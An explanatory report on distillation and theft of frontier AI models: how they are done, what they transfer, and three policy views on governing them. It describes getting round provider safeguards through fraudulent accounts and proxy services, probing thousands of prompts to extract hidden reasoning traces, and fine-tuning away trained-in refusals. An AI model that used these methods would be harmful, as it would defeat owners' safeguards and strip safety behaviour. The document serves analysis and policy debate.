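# Unlicensed copying and distillation of frontier AI models: how it is done, what it transfers and how it might be governed

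## What can be copied from an AI model, and what counts as unlicensed

Unlicensed copying of an AI model means reproducing the model, or what it can do, without its owner's permission. The issue arises mainly for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, because they cost the most to build. A copier can take the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, or can send the model many questions and train a different model on the answers, which is called distillation. Distillation leaves the original untouched on its owner's servers, and AI companies routinely distill their own models. Much of the debate about copying is over what, if anything, makes distillation wrong in some cases but not others.

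### How a language model is trained, and why owners keep the weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A new network's weights are more or less random, so its output is noise. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the last mistake smaller.

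The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. The score can come from people's preferences or, in maths and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use this later training to get models to write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer.

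Copied material usually enters a model through fine-tuning, which works the same way whether a person or another company's model wrote the example answers.

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that rate, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. If an owner published the weights, anybody could sell the same output at running cost. So companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model and receive answers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google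 unite to combat AI model copying in China*, they are betting that customers' fees will help offset the hundreds of billions of dollars they have spent on data centres and other infrastructure.

An API also lets the owner monitor requests, refuse some of them and fix faults for everyone at once. Nobody can recall weights after they are published. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file", meaning the file that holds the model's weights. Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published weights. Anyone may download these open-weight models, usually under a licence that sets conditions.

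### What the copier ends up holding

Someone who takes the weights has the model itself, including any capabilities the owner held back from customers. They can run it without an account and alter it by further training. RAND lists only two other things they need, which are the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it.

Someone who copies a model's behaviour never sees its weights. They collect the model's answers to a set of questions and use them to train a different model, with its own weights, that resembles the original on the kinds of task the questions covered. They also need a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in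 a smaller system (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

The design is the architecture together with the training methods. A copier who has only the design has no working model and must still pay to train one. Designs are harder to keep secret than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, whereas RAND points out that an engineer can carry an architecture in memory, and that many more staff need to know it than need access to the weights. A thief with the weights may be able to infer the architecture from their structure. It is also possible to recover some of a model's internal numbers or design from its answers, which is called model extraction. Extraction aims to learn what is inside the model, while distillation aims only to produce another model that behaves like it.

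### Distillation as ordinary practice

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says frontier companies "routinely distill their own models" into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that researchers at Hugging Face distilled from Google's BERT. It was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster than BERT, and kept 97 percent of its performance. In October 2024 OpenAI was encouraging its API customers to distil its leading models and giving them instructions for doing so. Distillation can need very little data. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000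 examples from stronger ones.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of abusing distillation but calls the technique legitimate and useful in research. The word "distillation" therefore applies whether or not the teacher model's owner has given permission. "Unauthorised distillation" is a neutral name for distillation that breaks the owner's terms. Anthropic prefers "distillation attack", which implies wrongdoing.

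### Five cases

| Case | What the copier takes | What permission is lacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An owner distils its own large model into a small one | Behaviour | None |
| A student project trains a model on a few thousand chatbot answers | Behaviour | Possibly the provider's, if the result competes with its products |
| A rival harvests millions of answers through false accounts | Behaviour | The provider's, both for the training and for the access |
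| An employee walks out with the weights | Weights, and usually the design with them | The owner's, for any use outside the job |
| A firm uses open weights in breach of their licence | Weights, which it was free to download | The owner's, for that particular use |

The student project is the hardest to classify. According to The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with its products, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Whether the project broke those terms depends largely on what "compete" means. The model belonged to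 Alibaba, which competes with OpenAI, but the university does not obviously do so, and nothing in the newspaper's report indicates that Alibaba commissioned the work.

The leading example of copying by a rival is an allegation from Anthropic. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both the figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard development technique and said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft. As in the student project, each answer becomes one training example. This case differs in its scale, the competing product at the end, and the false accounts, which would break the provider's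 rules even if nobody trained a model on the answers.

The employee and the firm that breaks a licence both end up with complete weights, but in different ways. The employee may have been allowed to handle the file at work but not to take it away. The firm obtained its copy legally and broke the licence afterwards, for instance by selling a product built on a model licensed only for research.

"Unlicensed" means only that the owner did not agree to the copying, which does not settle whether the copying is illegal. Reuters states flatly that distillation is not illegal, and a company's terms of use are not a statute.

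### Trained-in safety and external safeguards

A developer can make a model safer through training or through external safeguards. Trained-in safety is part of the model's weights. For example, the developer can train the model to refuse a request for help with building a weapon. External safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on requests and answers, software that monitors for suspicious patterns of use, and checks on who holds an account. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a related distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other components.

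Someone who steals a model's weights gets the safety behavior trained into them, but not the external safeguards that run on the owner's servers. The thief can soon remove that behavior by training the model further on harmful examples. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

It is less clear which safeguards carry over in distillation. The student's developer does not receive the teacher's filters and account checks, although the filters do affect the training data by keeping blocked answers out of it. Whether the teacher's habit of refusing passes to the student depends on what the answers contain and what the student learns from them. Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but does not say whether it means external safeguards or trained-in safety. The warning is trivially true of external safeguards,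 because training on answers does not copy a filter. For trained-in safety it is a prediction, and Anthropic's post reports no test of it.

### A short history to January 2025

Distillation began as a way to save money on running models. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed in 2006 that a small model could learn from the labels a larger one produced. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea at Google in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits them with the term "knowledge distillation" and lists older names for similar ideas, such as "model compression".

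Hinton and colleagues trained a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" network gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. When they removed every 3 from the student's training examples and then corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 when shown other digits. A student can evidently learn things that its training examples never show directly. This result relied on the full list of probabilities, though, and a customer who sees only a finished answer gets much less information from each query. Google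 owned both the teacher and the student in the paper's speech-recognition work, so permission was not an issue.

A year later, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, took the position of an outsider with nothing but paid access. Their targets were small prediction models on commercial services from Amazon and BigML. They trained the "victims" themselves, in their own accounts. One common type, logistic regression, takes a list of d numbers x and returns a probability

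p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the d numbers in w and the single number β are the model's secret parameters. Rearranging gives log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknowns. Each query supplies one such equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all d + 1 parameters. One Amazon model gave way after 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML, which needed a different method, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. When the service returned only its verdict and no probabilities, extraction still worked for many model types but needed up to 100 times more queries. Tramèr and colleagues also spelled out the commercial harm: an owner who recovers the cost of training by charging per query loses out if extraction costs less than the queries would have. Their targets were tiny next to a language model with billions of weights.

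Both routes to copying reached language models in March 2023. Meta had offered its new LLaMA model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak, and Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a takedown request in which the company said one online copy infringed copyright. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak intensified an existing debate over whether AI research should be open or closed.

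Ten days after the leak, a Stanford University team announced Alpaca, a cheap imitation of a chatbot (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started from 175 instructions written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more, with answers, for under $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. This is limited evidence that the two were equally good, because the judges were the five student authors, the test covered only single exchanges, and Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model. The team barred commercial use, partly because of LLaMA's licence and partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models. They put a content filter on their public demonstration, but acknowledged that users could get round it once they had the weights, or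 could train their own model.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI told Axios that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Axios also noted that news publishers and other creators were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission.

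DeepSeek answered that September, in exchanges with the referees of its paper in *Nature*. Its researchers stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They conceded that R1's base model had learned from the web, and so from whatever AI-generated text people had already posted there. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but thought that other groups' replications showed DeepSeek's method could probably work without them. A year later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI renewed the charge and named R1 among the models they said DeepSeek had trained on the output of American models.

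## Three views on what should be done about copying

Nearly everyone in the dispute over distillation accepts the technique itself. Anthropic, the most prominent accuser, calls it legitimate. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, as the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). People disagree about what makes some distillation wrong and what governments should do about it.

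On the security view, industrial-scale covert distillation is theft and a threat to national security, and governments should punish it. On the competition view, training on another model's outputs is ordinary learning and should stay lawful. On the access view, the wrongs are fraud, the use of stolen credentials and the theft of weights, so rules should target those acts rather than the training method. None of the three camps defends the theft of weights, so they argue almost entirely about distillation.

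### The security view

Anthropic, the White House science office and several American think tanks hold this view. The fullest argument for it is Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a March 2026 article by an analyst at the Law Reform Institute. OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence. According to that article, the company told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had found ways round its access restrictions. The argument runs as follows:

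1. Distillation gives the copier valuable capabilities for a small part of what they cost to develop.
2. The copy lacks the safeguards of the original.
3. Copying helps Chinese developers make up for the advanced chips that American export controls deny them.
4. AI companies can block accounts, but they cannot make copying cost the copier more than it is worth.

Conclusion: covert, industrial-scale distillation is theft and a security threat, and governments should punish it.

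The saving could be very large. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion since 2024 on computing for research and development. If a rival copies the results and gives them away, the Just Security article argues, American developers end up subsidising the world's AI market. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also worries that AI systems may soon speed up AI research, so capabilities copied now could help a rival build the next generation. MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training.

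How much capability a distillation campaign transfers is uncertain, as supporters of the security view admit. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published by Just Security in May, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. IAPS notes that a teacher's outputs do not always improve the student and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, but it recommends acting anyway as a precaution. American officials are more confident. CyberScoop reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI, in their joint advisory of September 2026, took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. According to The Straits Times, one US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

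The first worry about safeguards is misuse by criminals or terrorists. Anthropic argues that this danger multiplies if the copier publishes the weights, because the unprotected capabilities then spread beyond any government's control. The second worry is military use. The Just Security article cites the Jamestown Foundation, which found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. This worry would remain even if every safeguard survived distillation, because a developer working with an army could train the model to stop refusing.

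The chip argument starts from the American lead in computing power. The Just Security author cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Export controls are meant to preserve that gap, but distillation lets a developer obtain through an API some of the capabilities it lacks the chips to produce. Anthropic adds that outsiders then mistake the copier's progress for proof that the controls have failed. It also says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Distillation can both weaken the controls and be limited by them if it reduces the number of chips a developer needs without removing the need, though it weakens them less if it takes more chips.

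The Just Security article describes private defences as "triage". When Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts, the proxy services that run them supply new ones within hours. These services earn more when they pass on more requests, so they have no commercial reason to stop. The copier faces "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", which only a government can change. The article proposes trade restrictions first, then sanctions if the copying continues, with clear conditions for lifting them.

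Kratsios seems less pessimistic about private defences. He argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In November, people familiar with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of these people said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. This roughly fits the incentive argument that blocking one source makes copying harder but doesn't remove the copier's incentive to try another. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters.

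The four premises support the claim that covert distillation is a security threat, but not that it is theft, which would require the distiller to have taken something belonging to the model's owner. The Just Security author doesn't need to show theft, because the case rests on keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. IAPS, however, calls distillation attacks "IP theft at scale" in its March memo and suggests sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft, although it concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

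In a follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS asks Congress to settle the question by statute. Companies that the government identifies as attackers would be "deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using those companies' models, with exemptions for security and research. Both memos therefore support the security view, although the first memo's subtitle calls for "targeted" intervention, a word that supporters of the access view also like. IAPS distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms and without the matching investment, whether or not fake accounts are involved. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had already gone further in May 2025, recommending that Congress criminalise intentional distillation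 that violates terms of service.

### The competition view

China's government, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai and Chinese developers are the main holders of this view. American advocates of open models share some of its premises but stop short of its conclusion. The case is:

1. AI developers everywhere train on one another's outputs.
2. A model's outputs are not the property of the company that owns the model.
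3. Chinese developers have caught up mainly through their own engineering.
4. The companies that complain trained their own models on other people's work without asking.

Conclusion: training on outputs is ordinary learning and competition, and should stay lawful.

There is good evidence that distillation is widespread. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he said that AI companies generally distil each other, then answered "Partly". Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, recounts the exchange in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from both open and closed models. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common practice for "mutual learning" and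 accuses Washington of smearing it only when Chinese companies do it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

These examples differ in whether the owner agreed. Companies often publish open weights under permissive licences, and distilling such a model may need no further permission. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model by further training the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and admitted it only after developers found the Chinese model's name in the product's responses. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents this as Americans distilling a Chinese model, but training published weights further is not the same as distilling a model. xAI is a better example than Cursor because it distilled the models of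 a competitor whose terms forbid it.

Sokhansanj, who himself holds the access view, gives the clearest argument that outputs are not the owner's property. An AI system cannot be an author, so its owner does not automatically hold copyright in the text, and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs, so they are hard to call secret. Treating outputs as the owner's property would give the owner control over text it did not write. The Fudan analysts similarly complain that the White House memorandum on distillation treats learning from a model's answers as if it were copying the mechanisms and training data behind them.

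The analysts argue that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on specific tasks but cannot give it an efficient design. They credit DeepSeek with real advances in efficient design, including new forms of attention (the part of a network that relates each token to the others) that reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The Business Times reported that Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July 2026 that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that China's foreign ministry likewise credits technological self-reliance.

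The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, also argues that Chinese companies release their models very close in time to American ones and that some Chinese models lead in certain capabilities, neither of which one would expect of copies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a short gap between releases makes it harder to copy the newest American model but leaves plenty of time to distil the previous one. A model that learns some skills from another can also surpass it in others.

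Two people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters a more moderate account, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials do not defend every way of collecting outputs either, as their July remarks about intellectual-property theft made clear. According to one person who spoke to Reuters, Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training.

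### The complainants' own training data

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic has also faced a case over scraping Reddit. Five months after the settlement, it accused the three Chinese developers. Musk, who was not a neutral critic given his testimony about xAI, responded, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

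This criticism proves little as an attack on Anthropic's character, because even if the company has wronged others, copying its models could still wrong it. The criticism is more serious as a demand for consistency. American AI companies defend their use of other people's writing as fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If a model may learn from a novelist's book without the novelist's permission, those who object to another model learning from Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission need to explain the difference.

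One possible explanation is that the distiller accepted terms that forbid distillation, whereas someone who buys a novel usually makes no such promise. But as the Just Security author acknowledges, AI companies also scraped many websites in ways that may have broken those sites' terms. The author offers other distinctions. The alleged distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and they work in a country where the army can get commercial AI. Writers can sue an American company in an American court. Finally, the government has its own interest in national security, whatever the companies did. This last point holds even if every charge against Anthropic is true, but it justifies a security measure and gives no reason to call distillation theft.

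According to the Fudan analysts, a Californian court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but it let the authors' claims against Anthropic for acquiring and storing pirated copies go ahead. If the same distinction between training and acquiring the material applies to distillation, the training may be acceptable while the fake accounts are not. This is only an analogy, since answers bought through an API are not books, but it leads directly to the access view.

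### The access view

Sokhansanj and Lambert are the clearest holders of this view. Lambert thinks that "distillation attack" is a terrible name for what some Chinese developers are doing, because it ties a standard technique to misconduct. He would call the misconduct "jailbreaking or abuse", jailbreaking being the use of prompts that trick a model into doing what its owner has tried to prevent. Put together, their arguments come to this:

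1. A distiller gets answers of the kind the owner sells to ordinary customers, and never touches the weights.
2. Researchers and small companies depend on the same technique, and it is hard to say which models count as its products.
3. What sets the abusive campaigns apart is conduct such as using false identities, getting round bans and jailbreaking.
4. New rights over outputs would strengthen the largest AI companies at the public's expense.

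Conclusion: rules should punish fraud, the use of stolen credentials and the theft of weights, and leave the training method alone.

Sokhansanj allows an exception to the first premise for cases where distillers obtain material such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but he sees no evidence that this happens. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and Lambert considers it documented that Chinese developers work around APIs to get extra reasoning data. These statements don't contradict Sokhansanj's, because the attempts may have failed. If such attempts often succeed, distillers are getting something the owner never offered for sale.

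Lambert gives an example of why it is hard to define a distilled model. A developer uses a GPT model to write some examples and trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model then processes a huge number of documents, and the developer trains another model, often from scratch, on the results. Anyone enforcing a ban on training distilled models would have to decide whether this last model was distilled from GPT, which wouldn't be necessary to enforce a ban on fake accounts.

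He also fears that vague rules would deter people from using Chinese open-weight models, on which many Western academics and small companies rely. He estimates that building replacements would take at least six months. Nearly 200 American start-ups similarly asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

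Lambert also relays an argument from the investor Kevin Xu that Chinese developers who rely on distillation may never learn how to take the lead, so cutting them off could make them stronger in the long run. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the breakthroughs.

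Sokhansanj sees a new property right as the main danger. He argues that if every breach of a company's terms counts as theft, the idea of theft has no limit. AI companies learned from open-source software, published research and their users' data, and he objects to letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them. This is a more modest use of the argument about the complainants' training data. It counts against giving the complainants extra rights, though it does not excuse the distillers.

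His position depends partly on evidence that does not yet exist. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it removes safeguards. He would accept stronger measures if the risk proved serious, but he suspects it may not. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek drew far fewer exchanges from Claude than MiniMax did, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. This is weak evidence at best, because some exchanges are more useful than others. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a few accurate grades might be more useful than many ordinary replies.

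The access view also has support in industry. Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation and to address unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". It appeared in the same week that Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 (reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). By August the signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. OpenAI has thus both asked the government for help against distillers and signed a letter against restricting the technique.

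### Where the views part

The Chinese campaigns are a poor test of the three views, because the allegations combine fraud, competition and a foreign rival. Suppose instead that an American start-up opens an account in its own name, pays for a million answers and trains a competing model on them, against the provider's terms. This looks like a distillation attack by IAPS's definition, although the sanctions IAPS proposes are aimed at foreign companies. On the competition view, the law should not forbid any of this. On the access view, the start-up has broken the provider's terms of service but has not committed theft.

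A problem with the access view is that it would in effect let a model's owner decide who counts as a wrongdoer by choosing who may be a customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer therefore cannot query Claude directly without evading a restriction, while an American rival can do so from an ordinary account. A seemingly neutral rule against evasion would catch most Chinese developers who distil Claude but few American ones.

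The security and access views overlap a good deal in practice. Supporters of both want AI companies to share information about fraudulent accounts and want the government to help pursue the people who run them. Sokhansanj does not even rule out sanctions, though he doubts that they would stop distillation.

| Question | Security view | Competition view | Access view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation? | A significant part; some officials say most of it | Less than comes from their own engineering | Unknown, and worth studying before anyone restricts the method |
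| Do safeguards survive distillation? | Probably not | Washington uses security claims to exclude competitors | Unknown, and worth testing |
| Does distillation weaken chip controls? | Yes, because it makes up for missing chips | The United States is trying to monopolise computing power | Perhaps, but cutting it off could make Chinese developers stronger |
| Can AI companies deal with it alone? | No, because they cannot punish the copier | Ordinary distillation is not a problem to be solved | Partly; they need to share information and have legal support |
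| Who may train on a model's outputs? | Not a competitor who breaks the owner's terms | Anyone | Anyone who obtained them without fraud or evasion |
| Does it matter that the complainants trained on others' work? | Not to the government's interest in security | Yes, it shows a double standard | Yes, as a reason to give them no new rights over outputs |
| What should governments punish? | Covert, industrial-scale distillation and the services that enable it | At most, conduct that amounts to intellectual-property theft | Fraud, stolen credentials, evasion of bans and theft of weights |

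## How a model is distilled through its public interface

Distilling a model through its API involves much the same steps whether or not the owner has agreed to it. A developer picks the skills it wants, writes prompts that require them, collects answers from the model being distilled (the teacher), discards the bad ones and fine-tunes another model (the student) on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows, and the developer can use the teacher again to grade the student's attempts.

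### From a list of skills to a set of examples

The campaigns that Anthropic has reported mostly targeted programming, the use of software tools, and agentic work, in which a model plans and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. The prompts can look ordinary. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send that prompt once, but a distiller sends tens of thousands of variations because the student model needs examples of the skill applied to many different problems.

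The raw answers contain mistakes, refusals and near-duplicates, which the student would learn unless the developer filtered them out. To find mistakes, the developer can run a program to see if it works, or compare a maths answer with a known solution. It can ask a model to score answers that have no such test. Alibaba researchers described this kind of filtering in an April 2025 paper, one of the documents in a Reuters review that The Straits Times published. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

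Filtering can make the training set better than the teacher's typical answer. If the teacher solves a hard problem on one attempt in four, a developer who asks ten times has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution, and can discard the wrong ones. The developer pays for the ten queries once and can then reuse the solution to train every later student. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for developers short of computing power.

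### What the student learns from each word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues softened these probabilities with a number T, called the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T flattens them, so that the unlikely tokens carry more weight in training. If q_i are the student's probabilities, softened in the same way, the student's training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's distribution:

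KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. It becomes large when the student assigns a low probability to a token to which the teacher assigns a high one.

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "Tomorrow will be" and has three words to choose from, "sunny" with a probability of 0.7, "cloudy" with 0.2 and "snowy" with 0.1. (At T = 2 the probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, but this example uses T = 1.) An untrained student gives each word a probability of one third, and its divergence from the teacher is about 0.30. A training step changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the teacher's probability for that word minus the student's.

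An API customer often sees only the word that the teacher picked. The student can then only maximise the likelihood of the teacher's text, which means making this sum as large as possible:

Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token in position t of the teacher's answer. If the teacher happened to pick "sunny", training treats the probability of that word as 1 and of every other word as 0.

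| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training | Push when the student sees all the probabilities | Push when it sees only "sunny" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sunny | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| snowy | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

A student trained on all the teacher's probabilities learns from a single example that cloud is more likely than snow. If it is trained on only the chosen word, "sunny", it lowers the probabilities of both by the same amount, and the example doesn't show that the teacher gave any probability to other words. With enough training on this one example, the student will give "sunny" a probability of nearly 1.

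A distiller can recover the missing information by asking the same question many times, because the training updates from sampled words average out to the update from the full probabilities. With only ten answers, there is a 35 percent chance that "snowy" never appears, and only a 12 percent chance that the three words appear seven, two and one times, matching their probabilities. The student can also learn from many similar prompts together. The missing information matters less for programming or maths, where the distiller wants correct solutions and has little use for the teacher's exact probabilities.

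### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

If the prompt asks for 47 × 86 and the teacher replies only "4042", a student trained on that reply has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step. A reasoning trace might instead give 47 × 80 = 3760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum. Each step is easier to predict from the one before, and the same kinds of step come up in other problems.

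Training a student model on the answer alone maximises log q(a | x), where q is the probability the student assigns, x is the question and a is the answer. Training on the reasoning trace r as well maximises log q(r | x) + log q(a | x, r). The second term is easy to improve because the trace already contains most of the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The first term spreads the difficult part over the tokens of the trace, each of which is a training target, so a long trace can provide thousands of targets where the answer alone provides a few.

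SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar point in their joint advisory of September 2026, that traces teach a student model methods as well as facts. This is also why providers hide traces or show only summaries of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, claims that several Chinese developers obtained hidden reasoning traces. One of them tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful approaches in a larger campaign. Sokhansanj had seen no evidence of anyone obtaining this kind of hidden reasoning, but if the report is accurate, some distillers have.

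Some of the reasoning that distillers collect was never hidden. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude write step-by-step reasoning to fit completed answers. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answers, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

### The teacher as a grader

Fine-tuning teaches a student to continue text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student must continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which the teacher's examples may never contain. Reinforcement learning addresses this mismatch by training the student on its own scored attempts.

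An automatic check can't score an essay or legal analysis, so a developer may give a stronger model, the teacher, a list of criteria and have it grade the student's answers. The student can then improve without seeing any of the teacher's own answers. Suppose the student writes four answers and the teacher gives them 9, 4, 4 and 3 out of 10, for an average of 5. A common method makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, weighting each by its distance from the average (4, 1, 1 and 2).

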